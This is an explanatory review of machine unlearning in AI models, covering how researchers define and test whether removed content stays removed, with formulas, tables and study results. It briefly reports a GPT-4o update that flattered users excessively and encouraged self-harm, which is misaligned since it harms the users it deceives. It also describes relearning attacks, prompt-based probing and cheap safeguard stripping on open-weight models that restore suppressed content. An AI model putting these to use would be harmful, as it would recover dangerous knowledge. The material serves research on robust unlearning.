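# Whether machine unlearning can be made irreversible

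## What unlearning is supposed to remove

Machine unlearning is a branch of machine learning that studies how to change a trained AI model so that it no longer knows, or no longer produces, chosen content. The content may be one person's records, a novel, a kind of picture or a body of dangerous knowledge. According to *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026), Yinzhi Cao and Junfeng Yang coined the term in 2015 for systems that could forget data "completely and quickly". The field stayed small for some years and then grew fast. In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) counted 810 preprints up to early December 2024, more than half of them from that year.

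*Position* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026) reviews earlier tests showing that small amounts of further training can bring supposedly forgotten content back. Whether anyone can prevent this depends partly on what an unlearning method removes from a model.

### What a model holds

A modern AI model is a neural network, which is made of layers of simple processing units connected to each other. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight, and large models have billions of them. Training sets the weights by repeatedly running examples through the network, measuring the error in the result, and adjusting the weights slightly to reduce it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the long first stage, pre-training, uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips for weeks or months. Fine-tuning is further training that starts from weights that already work,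 usually on a much smaller dataset. Many unlearning methods are a kind of fine-tuning, and so are relearning tests, in which researchers train an unlearned model further to see whether the content returns.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its weights determine a probability for every possible next token, given the text so far. The program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. A diffusion model, the usual kind of image generator, starts from random noise and removes a little of it at each of many steps, guided by the user's prompt, until a picture is left. Training adds noise to real pictures and adjusts the weights until the network can estimate the added noise.

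The main difference between a model and a database is that a model doesn't look anything up. An operator who receives a deletion request can find the row in a database and erase it, but a model has no rows. Each training example changed a great many weights, each weight reflects a great many examples, and nobody can simply read off which part of a weight's value came from which document.

A model can also produce information that no training document contains, which complicates unlearning further. Bogen and colleagues call this "latent" information, as opposed to "observed" information, which appears in the training data. Suppose there is one training text in which Carlos is going to a party at Susan's house on Thursday, and another in which Susan lives in Philadelphia. A model trained on both may produce the statement that Carlos will be in Philadelphia on Thursday, but a developer who searches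 the training data for that statement will find nothing to delete.

### Retraining from scratch as the standard

In most unlearning research, the forget set contains the examples whose influence the developer wants to remove. The retain set contains the examples whose influence the developer wants to keep, including the abilities they support. In the classic formulation, the retain set is the rest of the training data. Training on all the data produces the original model, and applying an unlearning method to that model produces the unlearned model. Training from scratch on only the retain set produces the retrained model, which is the usual standard of comparison because the forget set had no influence on its weights.

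"Influence" has an exact sense here, which is counterfactual. Triantafillou and colleagues take up a score that Vitaly Feldman proposed in 2020 for a single training example *x*:

score(*x*) = Pr[a model trained with *x* gets *x* right] − Pr[a model trained without *x* gets *x* right]

The probabilities account for randomness in training, since two runs on the same data give slightly different weights. If a photo of a cat is mislabeled "chair", models trained with it may learn to answer "chair" while models trained without it will not, so the score is high. A correctly labeled cat photo in a large collection scores close to zero, because models learn the same thing from the other cat photos. Removing it should change almost nothing, and the retrained model will still recognize the cat. By this standard, unlearning can succeed even if the model still gets examples in the forget set right.

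For that reason, Triantafillou and colleagues propose dividing what the field calls "unlearning" into two terms. "Untraining" would mean undoing the effect of particular examples, and "unlearning" would mean removing a whole concept or behavior of which the forget set is only a sample. A request to delete one person's data calls for untraining, while removing a model's ability to help with weapons calls for unlearning. The proper comparison for the latter is a model retrained without any example of that ability, though they concede that in practice a developer may be unable to list all such examples.

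Cost keeps developers from simply retraining. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that building a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and a developer who retrained after every deletion request would pay much of that again each time. *Causal Routing for Unlearning* (2026) describes retraining as computationally intractable for large language models. Developers could save money by collecting requests and handling them together at the next scheduled training run. However, *Technologist Roundtable* (Gray and Smith, 2025), a summary of a meeting between researchers and data protection regulators, reports doubts about this approach because, as model families mature, developers may prefer updating an old base model to training a new one.

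A developer can also plan ahead by organizing training so that a deletion requires redoing only part of it, or by saving a copy of the model before introducing data that may later have to be removed. Both procedures keep the full guarantee of retraining. But they cannot be applied to a model already trained without them, and Bogen and colleagues give Llama 3 405B, a large model from Meta, as an example.

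The remaining option is approximate unlearning, which starts from the original weights and adjusts them. The simplest version, gradient ascent, reverses training on the forget set by shifting the weights to increase the error on those examples. *A Survey on Generative Model Unlearning* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes it as unstable in large models. Later methods add terms that preserve the model's other behavior.

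IBM's *원하지 않는 콘텐츠를 “잊도록” 대형 언어 모델을 학습시키기*, an article in Korean on teaching language models to "forget", contrasts the months and millions of dollars that retraining takes with an unlearning run on a Llama model that took 224 seconds. The run cut the model's toxicity score from 15.4% to 4.8% without loss of accuracy. This reduction is useful, but the score measures only what the model writes. The article doesn't compare the model with one retrained without toxic text, so unlearning may have had a different effect from retraining.

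Feng and colleagues reject retraining as the standard for generative models because it costs too much, because separate runs end at different weights, and because a retrained model may still generalize to the removed samples from similar data. The cost objection is weak, since researchers can retrain small models to test a method, and TOFU, a widely used benchmark, comes with a retrained model for this purpose. Researchers can also handle differences between runs by comparing the whole spread of models that each procedure yields. The objection about similar data is serious because its force depends on the aim of unlearning. A retrained model that still generalizes to the forget set meets the aim of removing that set's influence, but retraining is the wrong target if the aim is that the content should never appear.

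### Removal and suppression

Bogen and colleagues based their argument on the difference between removal and suppression in a 2025 position paper at the machine learning conference NeurIPS. Removal means eliminating the influence of chosen training data on the weights. Their example is a text model that a developer retrains from scratch without any page from a particular web domain. Those pages cannot have affected the new model because training never used them. Suppression means stopping chosen content from appearing in outputs, whatever the weights still hold. The clearest example is an output filter, a separate program that checks what the model has written and blocks certain material before the user sees it, without changing the weights.

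Filtering a model's outputs and removing data from the model are not substitutes for each other. A filter does not help someone who objects to a company training on her data at all. Removal does not guarantee that unwanted content stays out of the outputs, because a model can produce content it never saw by generalizing from other data.

Many methods called unlearning fall between these examples because they alter the weights but aim only to change the outputs. Yoon and colleagues sort them by intent into methods that lower the probability of certain words, scramble the network's internal activity on certain topics, overwrite one fact with another, or train the model to decline. In a well-known case of overwriting, Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich at Microsoft fine-tuned a Llama 2 model to forget the Harry Potter books. When asked who Harry Potter was, the original model described the hero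 of J.K. Rowling's novels. The altered model, as IBM recounts, described a British actor, writer and director. An observer can infer very little from the new answer about whether the old one is still in the weights.

Yoon and colleagues would reserve "machine unlearning" for methods that aim to match a retrained model. They object mostly to how unlearning is measured. Common tests count it as success when a model fails to reproduce a reference answer, so a model that refuses every question gets an excellent score, although a retrained model might well have given a partly correct reply. WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on biological, chemical and computer security hazards, also treats a lower score as better, and it has no precise forget set from which anyone could build the retrained model. The proposed definition is stricter than ordinary usage and unlikely to replace it, but the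 objection is sound. A low score on such a test is evidence that knowledge has been suppressed, but doesn't establish whether it has been removed. Hughes (2026), in *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember*, reports a Microsoft study in which reworded questions and strategic prompts exposed the same gap between suppression and removal.

The experts Gray and Smith heard from in July 2025 agreed that developers were not yet routinely using retraining or approximate unlearning to meet such demands. Most developers relied on filters instead.

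### Who wants content gone for good

The oldest demand is to remove personal data. Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to have companies erase their data. Machine learning researchers often read it as covering models trained on that data, though how it applies to models is still disputed. The Delhi High Court held on May 29, 2026, in a case about online court records, that the right to privacy includes a right to be forgotten. Lawyers interviewed for *Individual privacy gets into AI tangle* (Mishra, 2026) said that deleting the source does not clear a model that has already learned from it, and that the law should focus on what models disclose. The EU's Court of Justice set a precedent for this compromise in 2019, when it required Google to hide certain search results from users in member states without necessarily requiring deletion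 of the underlying data. Suppression may therefore satisfy some privacy claims, but a person who never consented to the training has a claim to removal.

Copyright owners face a similar choice. AI companies have told musicians that they can take songs out of a model after training, but Houghton (2026) is somewhat skeptical of this claim in *Can AI Unlearn Music?* American courts ask whether an output is "substantially similar" to a protected work, and no program can measure this reliably. A filter that blocks pictures of Spiderman must itself contain a good deal of information about Spiderman. If owners rely on suppression, the system still holds their material, and they depend on the company to keep the filter on.

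The case for removal is much stronger for illegal imagery, such as child sexual abuse material. Bogen and colleagues single it out as an area where removal may be necessary, though not sufficient. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that modified versions of publicly available diffusion models have become the most common tools for making synthetic abuse images of children. The people who make these images have strong reason to reverse anything a developer did to prevent it.

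Dangerous knowledge, chiefly about biological, chemical and computer attacks, is the hardest target to define. A few items, such as the molecular structure of the smallpox virus, are clear candidates for deletion. Much of the rest can be derived from ordinary knowledge. A high school chemistry course contains enough to derive the formulas of toxic molecules, and nobody wants a model without high school chemistry. It is also uncertain how much a model's knowledge contributes to an attack. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), the biosecurity researcher Steph Guerra describes getting information from a model as one small step on a long path to an attack. But the people who try to recover dangerous knowledge are the most determined opponents unlearning faces, and they need only one success.

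### Why published weights raise the stakes

Suppression can work well as long as a developer keeps the weights on its own servers, because the developer controls the filters, can watch for misuse and can withdraw a bad version. In April 2025, OpenAI went back to the previous version of GPT-4o after outside testers found that an update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm.

OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b as an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download its weights. Casper and colleagues put its downloads at over three million a month. A developer can stop distributing such a model but cannot recall the copies. Anyone with a copy can switch off any filters, which are separate programs, and train the weights further on any data they like without anyone monitoring them. They also don't have to pay for the original training. Guerra and her colleagues at RAND tested several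 open-weight models and found it trivial and cheap to strip out their safeguards. Those safeguards were mainly trained refusals, so the finding doesn't show how easily unlearning could be reversed, but anyone trying to reverse it would have the same kind of access.

Open-weight models lag the leading closed models by only several months, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). Closed weights can also leak or be stolen, although the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no publicly confirmed theft as of December 2025.

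Open-weight models can be protected only by safeguards that are in the weights themselves and survive further training. Casper and colleagues argue that, with enough data and fine-tuning, people can undo even these safeguards in any model, so developers can only hope to make the work onerous enough. The same is true of a model retrained from scratch without the forget set, since anyone who has the missing data can teach it the missing content.

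## What "irreversible" can mean

Further training could restore any unlearned content, so researchers use "irreversible" in a narrower sense. The three common definitions differ in whether the tester trains the model further before judging it, and in which other model the tester compares it with.

### No output on chosen prompts

The weakest definition concerns only what a model produces as it stands. Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Erased or Dormant?*, write it as a formula for image generators, where researchers usually call unlearning "concept erasure":

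for every prompt *c* in *C*: supp(*p*(*x* | *c*)) ∩ *X* = ∅

*C* is the set of prompts the developer has chosen to block, and *X* is the set of pictures that show the unwanted content. The term *p*(*x* | *c*) is the probability that the model produces picture *x* in response to prompt *c*. The support, "supp", is the set of pictures whose probability is above zero. The formula requires this set to share no pictures with *X*, so that no blocked prompt can lead to an unwanted picture.

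This condition is too weak for two reasons. A developer who wants to erase churches can block "a photo of a church" but can't list every wording that might lead to one. The condition also applies only to the current weights, and a model can meet it while keeping most of what it learned about churches. Liu and Zhang propose that a concept is not really gone if a small change to the weights and a rewording of the prompt can together give an unwanted picture a probability above zero. They found that brief fine-tuning brought back many of the objects and artistic styles that two popular erasure methods had suppressed.

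Their proposal is too strict. It doesn't define how small a "small" change must be, and it counts any probability above zero, so even a model that had never seen a church might fail it. Liu and Zhang compared their fine-tuned models only with the original model, not with one trained without the concept. Their result therefore shows that the pictures are easy to restore, but not how much of the restored ability was still in the weights before fine-tuning.

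Testers can also strengthen the definition by asking each question in more ways. In *Unlearning That Lasts*, Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025) asked a language model each question about the forget set in 15 paraphrases, with and without unrelated questions and answers in front. They counted a fact as forgotten only if the model failed every version. Compared with asking once, this raised the measured accuracy of unlearned models by up to 43%. This is a much better test of suppression, but it still doesn't change the weights.

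### Lasting loss after relearning

Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, judge a model after training it further. They write *E* for a model's score on a set of tasks *T*, and define two losses relative to the original model:

Δᵤ(*T*) = *E*(original model, *T*) − *E*(unlearned model, *T*)

Δᵣ(*T*) = *E*(original model, *T*) − *E*(relearned model, *T*)

The relearned model is the unlearned model after a short further training run. Forgetting is reversible if Δᵣ on the forget set is close to zero, meaning that the relearned model has recovered almost all of its original score, and irreversible if Δᵣ stays far above zero. Separately, forgetting is catastrophic if it causes collateral damage, with Δᵤ large on both the forget set and the retain set, and non-catastrophic if Δᵤ is close to zero on the retain set. Of the four possible combinations, developers want only irreversible,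 non-catastrophic forgetting.

Xu and colleagues tested this mainly on two open-weight language models. They made Yi-6B forget scientific abstracts from arXiv and computer code from GitHub, and Qwen-2.5-7B forget mathematical problems. Their six main methods were variants of gradient ascent, of negative preference optimization (NPO), which penalizes a model for assigning high probability to the forget set, and of training on random labels. Runs handled either a single deletion request or up to 100 in a row, each starting from the weights left by the previous one. For relearning, they allowed no more data than the forget set contained and no access to the original training corpus. The main runs used the forget set itself.

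The original Yi-6B scored 78.9% on the forget set and 65.5% on the retain set. These runs illustrate the four regimes:

| Regime | Unlearning run | Forget set: unlearned → relearned | Retain set: unlearned → relearned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible, catastrophic | Gradient ascent, 100 requests, moderate learning rate | 9.1% → 80.0% | 6.2% → 65.0% |
| Reversible, non-catastrophic | UnDIAL (imitating its own adjusted outputs), low learning rate | 46.5% → 79.5% | 59.4% → 65.1% |
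| Irreversible, catastrophic | Gradient ascent, 100 requests, high learning rate | 0.0% → 2.1% | 0.0% → 1.8% |
| "Seemingly" irreversible, non-catastrophic | WAGLE (changing only the most influential weights), 50 requests, relearning on retain-set data only | 37.8% → 46.9% | 55.9% → 58.3% |

The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights. Raising it, or adding requests, moved models from the reversible regimes to the irreversible, catastrophic one, where the loss in these runs was permanent only because the method had wrecked the model. The same happened with mathematics. After six requests, gradient ascent had cut Qwen's score on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, from 80.1% to zero, and relearning restored it to 77.8%. After 100 requests at the same learning rate, relearning restored nothing.

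The boundaries between regimes are loose, because Xu and colleagues set no thresholds for "close to zero". The WAGLE run counts as non-catastrophic although the model lost 9.6 points on the retain set. They also give an NPO run with six requests as an example of loss that is easy to recover, but its forget-set accuracy did not recover, going from 71.6% after unlearning to 71.2% after relearning.

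They also looked for a way to predict reversibility without relearning. Their measure, mean PCA distance, is how far unlearning shifts the network's internal activity along the two directions in which the original model's activity varied most, averaged over the layers. It worked well for gradient ascent on Yi-6B, where the distance was about 133 at the high learning rate, which left the content lost, and about 12 at the moderate one, where the content returned. But distances aren't comparable between methods. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an NPO run with a distance of 1.26 recovered to 43.6%, while a gradient ascent run with a larger distance, 2.56, recovered to 77.2%.

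### Why the irreversible case depended on the data

Xu and colleagues saw no irreversible, non-catastrophic forgetting in their main experiments. It appeared only when they switched to WAGLE and also restricted the relearning data. In one run, they used half of the retain set for relearning. In another, at a higher learning rate, they used only unrelated text, in a quantity equal to the forget set. In this second run, the model had lost 14.1 points on the retain set before relearning, and relearning raised its forget-set score from 27.8% to 31.5%. Runs with unrelated text on Qwen3-8B and Llama-3-8B gave similar results, with forget-set gains of 4.7 and 7.2 points.

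Another of their experiments shows how much the choice of data matters. They took a Yi-6B model that gradient ascent had reduced to 0% on the forget set and relearned it with different kinds and amounts of data:

| Relearning data, as a share of the forget set's size | Drawn from the forget set | Drawn from the retain set | Unrelated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 67.3% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| 30% | 75.8% | 11.2% | 6.5% |
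| 60% | 77.1% | 45.2% | 38.8% |
| 100% | 79.2% | 75.9% | 65.7% |

A tester who had stopped at 30% with unrelated text would have found a score of 6.5% and called the forgetting irreversible. A third of that amount, taken from the forget set, brought the same model to 67.3%. The WAGLE models were not tested with forget-set data, so these runs don't show whether a tenth of the forget set would have restored them too. The full amount of unrelated text did far more to restore the gradient ascent model than the WAGLE one. This is evidence that WAGLE resists unrelated text, which is a much weaker property than irreversibility.

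Singh and colleagues call their forgetting "almost irreversible" in their paper's subtitle, and this claim also depends on the relearning data. Their method trains a model to answer "No idea" to questions about the forget set. Their main evidence is that little of the forgotten content returned after fine-tuning on other topics or on the retain set. Unlike in the WAGLE runs, they also fine-tuned on part of the forget set, and they report that the model's answers revealed little or nothing of the rest. This test is more informative because someone trying to recover the content may well have a few examples of it.

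A deeper problem with measuring lasting loss is that a model's score after relearning could reflect either old knowledge coming back or new learning. Xu and colleagues trained an unlearned model on the whole forget set and then tested it on the same set. In the run with a moderate learning rate, the relearned model scored higher than the original, 80.0% to 78.9%. Xu and colleagues suggest that unlearning may have reorganized the model helpfully, but the extra training on the test material is a simpler explanation.

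Relearning on unrelated text avoids this problem, but it can also raise scores by restoring general abilities. Gradient ascent had destroyed these abilities along with the targeted content, and a model that can write ordinary English and code again will do better even on abstracts and code it has never seen. This probably explains some of the recovery to 65.7%. A model retrained without the forget set would show how much, because it would still have the general abilities, but Xu and colleagues did not test one.

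### Relearning parity

Comparing an unlearned model with the original shows how much unlearning changed. As *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) points out, only a comparison with retrained models can show whether the change was the right one. Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025), in *From Dormant to Deleted*, build this comparison into the relearning test itself. They split the forget set into a part for relearning and a part held out for testing. Then they fine-tune both the unlearned model and a retrained model, in the same way, on the retain set plus the relearning part. Their condition for success is relearning parity:

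accuracy of the relearned unlearned model ≤ accuracy of the relearned retrained model

with accuracy measured on the held-out part. The retrained model has no old knowledge of the forget set to recover, so its gain measures what anyone could teach a model from the relearning data. Anything the unlearned model gains beyond that must come from what unlearning left behind. Siddiqui and colleagues assume that the person doing the relearning has the unlearned model's weights, all of the retain set and a limited number of forget-set examples, possibly none. They exclude the case in which that person has the entire forget set, because relearning then becomes trivial. In their small image classifiers, where retraining was affordable, many well-known methods failed the test.

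*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) applies the same idea to language models fine-tuned on harmless data. Ideally, such data should not lead a retrained model to produce the forgotten content, so if an unlearned model produces it, the unlearning was incomplete.

The baseline can be far from zero. In *Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026), image classifiers retrained without one of their ten classes scored 0% on the missing class, but between 12.2% and 54.1% after a relearning procedure, depending on the class. Presumably, much of what they had learned from the other nine classes carried over. The retrained model that reached 54.1% reached only 14.7% with an older relearning procedure. A tester who sees an unlearned model recover to 50% therefore needs to know how a retrained model scores after the same procedure before drawing any conclusion.

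Parity can hold for one kind of content and fail for another. *UNO* (2025) compares unlearned image generators with retrained ones after 50 steps of relearning. Every unlearned model produced less of the forgotten content than the retrained model when that content was handwritten digits, but regained more when it was photographs of celebrities' faces.

Siddiqui and colleagues define parity in two slightly different ways, which can conflict. Their verbal definition requires that the unlearned model's accuracy not increase more than the retrained model's, while their formula requires that its final accuracy not be higher. Suppose an unlearned model refuses every question and starts at 0%, a retrained model starts at 30%, and both reach 40% after fine-tuning. The unlearned model satisfies the formula but not the verbal definition, because it gained 40 points and the retrained model gained only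 10. The final score is the better criterion if the concern is what someone could get out of the model. The larger gain is still worth reporting, since it suggests that unlearning had pushed the model's accuracy below a retrained model's and that fine-tuning merely undid this.

Parity also needs a condition on usefulness. Without one, the Yi-6B model that gradient ascent wrecked, which scored 2.1% after relearning, would very likely satisfy parity. Siddiqui and colleagues therefore also require that unlearning not sacrifice accuracy on ordinary test data. A stricter standard than parity would require proof that the unlearned model's weights are statistically close to those of a retrained model.

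### A worked comparison

Suppose an original model scores 90% on the forget set. Unlearning reduces this to 30%, and brief fine-tuning brings it back to 85%. A retrained model also starts at 30%, because of general knowledge and guessing, but the same fine-tuning raises it only to 40%.

Both models fail a literal reading of the definition based on chosen prompts, even before any fine-tuning, because each still gets 30% of the answers right. The unlearned model passes a looser reading, which only requires it to score no better than a model that never saw the content. Its later rise to 85% doesn't change either result.

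Under Xu and colleagues' definition, the unlearned model's remaining loss is 90 − 85 = 5 points, so the forgetting is reversible. The retrained model's loss is 90 − 40 = 50 points, which counts as irreversible. The unlearned model also fails relearning parity, since its 85% is 45 points above the retrained model's 40%. The two definitions that involve further training agree, and both seem right because the unlearned model had kept most of the content.

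If the fine-tuning data contains the whole forget set, the retrained model reaches 88% and the unlearned model, say, 89%. The retrained model's remaining loss is only 2 points, so its forgetting also counts as reversible under Xu and colleagues' definition, although it had never learned the content and had nothing to recover. Parity in its original form can't be assessed, because no part of the forget set remains for testing. If the tester uses the whole forget set for the test, the models finish one point apart, which shows only that both can learn.

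The same problem arises without any relearning if the forget set is as easy as the correctly labeled cat photos, which a retrained model still recognizes. The retrained model's loss on the forget set is then close to zero, so even perfect removal would count as reversible under Xu and colleagues' definition. Parity handles this case correctly because it uses the retrained model as the standard.

### What a definition has to name

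Anyone can teach a trainable model the content again, so a claim that unlearning is irreversible makes sense only relative to a particular attempt at relearning. The claim has to specify the data, compute, access and baseline.

The right data for testing whether unlearning can be reversed depend on who might try to reverse it. Someone who already has every document in a forget set has less need for a language model to repeat them, so testing with the entire set may be a poor measure of the real risk. Image generators are different because a person with a few pictures may want thousands of new ones. For most purposes, a small sample of the forget set is more realistic than the whole set or none of it, and it leaves enough data for a held-out test.

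Compute matters because a model that doesn't relearn the removed information in a short training run may do so in a longer one. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) gives every model the same budget of 50 documents, five passes through them and at most 500 training steps. It claims only to rank models at that budget, and acknowledges that a stronger test would recover more from all of them. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) instead measures how long relearning takes, but that also depends on the test setup. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, define recovery time only for a stated training procedure, dataset and target error, and prove that removing information does not by itself guarantee slow recovery.

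Whether unlearning is irreversible can depend on a person's access to the model. Xu and colleagues tried to recover the forget set from a collapsed Yi-6B model by rewording the questions, adding a prefix meant to get around safeguards, showing it five examples and storing its weights at lower precision. None of these methods raised its accuracy above 0.03%, but fine-tuning raised it to 78.2%. The loss was therefore irreversible for a user who could only send prompts, but almost fully reversible for anyone with the weights.

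The baseline is the hardest of the four to supply. *UNO* leaves its largest image dataset out of the relearning comparison because training another generator from scratch would have taken too many resources. For some abilities, the baseline may not exist. Triantafillou and colleagues give the example of edge detection, which an image model can learn from almost any of its training images, so there is no natural subset to leave out when retraining.

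Developers usually train language models in stages, and the order of those stages also affects the result of unlearning methods that use only the forget set. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (Yu, He and colleagues, 2025) proves this for two copies of a simplified linear model trained on the same datasets in opposite orders. When gradient ascent is applied to both, their predictions move apart exponentially with the number of steps, so the two cannot both end up matching the same retrained model. In language models with 1 billion to 14 billion parameters, the damage that unlearning did to GSM8K scores differed by more than 20% between orders.

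This result rules out a general guarantee that methods in that class will match a retrained model. It doesn't cover methods that also use the retain set. Parity is still useful, because it requires only that the unlearned model regain no more than the retrained one. The result does mean that a tester should report the order of the training stages and keep it the same when retraining.

A developer could make a checkable claim that training an unlearned model for 500 steps on a tenth of the forget set, with full access to the weights, restores no more of the other nine tenths than the same training does in a model retrained without the forget set. If the claim doesn't specify the training data, a developer can make almost any method look irreversible by choosing unhelpful text, and a critic can make even a retrained model look reversible by training it on the whole forget set.

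## Why suppressed knowledge comes back in language models

Most unlearning methods for language models fine-tune the model with an unusual loss function, the quantity that training reduces. In ordinary training, the loss is the model's prediction error. An unlearning loss instead falls as the model gets worse at the forget set, or as its internal activity on that set becomes abnormal. Four common losses do this in different ways, but none measures what knowledge remains in the weights.

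### What the main methods change

For gradient ascent, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, write the loss as:

L(GA) = average over the forget set of log π(*y* | *x*)

Here π(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the model gives to the correct text *y* after the prompt *x*. Training originally raised this probability, and gradient ascent lowers it again. But gradient ascent starts from the finished weights and uses only the forget set, while the original training mixed those examples with the rest of the data. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj et al., 2026) concludes that gradient ascent takes the model along a new path instead of retracing the original training, and leaves its internal representations largely intact.

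This loss also has no lower limit, because the logarithm of a probability falls without bound as the probability approaches zero. Zhang, Lin and colleagues show, using a simple classifier, that an example the model already gets completely wrong still moves the weights by a constant amount at each step. The weights therefore keep moving after the model stops outputting the content, and the model soon produces gibberish. Developers have to stop training early, and they usually decide when by looking at the model's outputs.

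Gradient difference adds ordinary training on the retain set to prevent this damage. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, write it as:

L(GD) = −L(forget) + α · L(retain)

L(forget) and L(retain) are the ordinary prediction errors on the forget and retain sets, and α sets how much the retain set counts. With α at zero, the method is plain gradient ascent. The retain term keeps the model usable, but it also favors narrow changes. Facts in the forget set share vocabulary, grammar and background knowledge with the retain set, so the term probably protects much of what the model relied on to produce those facts.

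NPO slows gradient ascent down as it succeeds. Its loss compares the model's current probability for a forget-set answer with the original model's probability, π₀:

L(NPO) = (2/β) · average over the forget set of log(1 + *r*^β), where *r* = π(*y* | *x*) / π₀(*y* | *x*)

β is a positive constant. Differentiating the loss gives the same training step as gradient ascent, multiplied by 2*r*^β / (1 + *r*^β). At the start, *r* is 1 and so is the multiplier. If β is 1, the multiplier drops to about 0.02 by the time an answer has a hundredth of its original probability. Training therefore fades out for examples that the model has stopped producing, and Zhang, Lin and colleagues prove that the slide toward collapse is exponentially slower than under gradient ascent. They tested NPO on TOFU, whose questions concern 200 invented authors. It was the first method to give reasonable results when forgetting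 half of the data or more, while earlier methods struggled with 10%. The drawback is that training fades out once an answer is improbable, even if the weights still contain it.

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) acts on a model's internal activity. At any given layer, the network represents each token *t* as a list of numbers, *h*(*t*). Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, give the forgetting part of the loss as:

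L(RMU) = average over the forget set of Σₜ ‖*h*(*t*) − *c*·*u*‖²

The vector *u* is a random direction, and *c* sets its length. Reducing this loss drives the activity for every token of forget-set text toward the same meaningless point, so later layers receive little usable information. A separate term keeps the activity on harmless text close to what it was. RMU can succeed by training the model to detect a topic and scramble its own activity, without changing the weights that store the facts. Deeb and Roger cite evidence that this happens. Linear probes, simple classifiers trained to read answers from a model's internal activity, do poorly on RMU models, yet other researchers have extracted the knowledge with specially written prompts.

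### A test of what the weights still hold

In October 2024, Deeb and Roger published an early test of whether unlearning removes information from a model's weights. Their definition of removal is strict. If a model has unlearned whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949, its weights should be the same, apart from randomness in training, as they would have been had the other year been correct. Formally, the mutual information between the unlearned weights and the answer is zero.

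Nobody can calculate this directly for a large model, so the researchers approximated it with a held-out relearning test like the one Siddiqui and colleagues later used. They made the model unlearn all the facts, fine-tuned it on a random subset, T, and measured its accuracy on the rest, V.

The test depends on the facts in T and V being independent. Deeb and Roger's dataset of historical events includes Juan Carlos I becoming King of Spain in 1975 and Pac-Man coming out in 1980, and nobody could work out one from the other. If training on the king's accession helps a model date Pac-Man, it must have made the model more likely or better able to use information it already held. Earlier relearning tests often used related facts, so testers had to either train on very few examples or risk teaching the model the answers. With independent facts, Deeb and Roger could train on 628 questions and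 test on another 157.

They ran the test mainly on Llama 3 8B, with four datasets. Three covered knowledge from pre-training: dates of 20th-century events, general knowledge from the multiple-choice exam MMLU, and a version of WMDP without overlapping questions. The fourth contained random birth years for invented people, which they first had to teach the model by fine-tuning. They unlearned plain sentences but used multiple-choice questions for relearning and testing, since real unlearning should remove a fact in any format. Their measure of success was:

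recovery rate = accuracy on V of the unlearned model after training on T ÷ accuracy on V of the original model after training on T

For knowledge from pre-training, the recovery rate was above 88% for gradient difference, RMU and a third method that trains the model on wrong answers. These figures are for runs that lowered the model's accuracy on the retain set by no more than 5%. Even when RMU was strong enough to reduce that accuracy to 25%, the historical dates largely came back.

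The recovery rate somewhat overstates how much knowledge returned, because it includes lucky guesses. Suppose the original model answers 60% of four-option questions correctly. A model that knows nothing would get 25% by guessing, which is a recovery rate of 42%. A recovery rate of 88% would mean an accuracy of about 53%, which is still roughly four-fifths of the original model's advantage over guessing.

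For the invented birthdays, RMU again had a high recovery rate, but the rates for gradient difference and training on wrong answers were below 35%, not far above chance. An earlier draft had reported recovery here too, until a reviewer's question led to the discovery that some names appeared twice with different birthdays. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes relatively superficial changes that are easier to reverse than those of pre-training. They tried only one dataset of this kind, but the result suggests that a method could pass a benchmark such as TOFU, in which a model learns invented facts and then has them removed, and still fail on knowledge from pre-training.

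They also checked that the test can detect knowledge known to be present. They taught a model the birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then unlearned them by changing only the second half. Accuracy on the forget set dropped to 35%, although the birthdays must still have been in the first half. Training on T quickly raised accuracy to 83%.

A low recovery rate is weaker evidence than a high one. If a method hid each fact in a separate part of the network, exposing the facts in T might not expose those in V. The test also can't cover general abilities such as programming, since no one can divide them into independent facts.

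Later researchers have adopted the test and mostly confirmed the result. Xiao and colleagues ran it on Llama 3.1 8B with the computer security questions from WMDP. RMU cut accuracy from 57.6% to 28.7%, and training on T raised it to 54.6%. The best of their own variants, which alter less prominent features of the model's internal activity, reached only 31.6% after the same training. *Beyond Superficial Forgetting* (2025) also uses the test and the birthday dataset, but it defines recovery as the rise in accuracy after relearning, so its figures aren't comparable with Deeb and Roger's rates. Shankar and colleagues found no method in the families they reviewed that produces a model equivalent to a retrained one.

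Xiao and colleagues also offer an explanation. A model's internal activity on the forget set varies a great deal along a few directions and only slightly along many others. Unlearning mostly changes the activity along the few dominant directions, and relearning often reversed more than 90% of those changes. In a simplified linear model of training, they derive the share of the change along direction *k* that relearning reverses:

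share reversed ≈ 1 − exp(−*c* · σₖ² · *T*)

Here σₖ² is the variance along that direction, *T* is the number of relearning steps and *c* is a positive constant. A direction with a hundred times the variance recovers a hundred times as fast. The derivation assumes that the relearning text produces activity along the same dominant directions as the forget set. Text on an unrelated subject could meet that condition.

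### Recovery from harmless data

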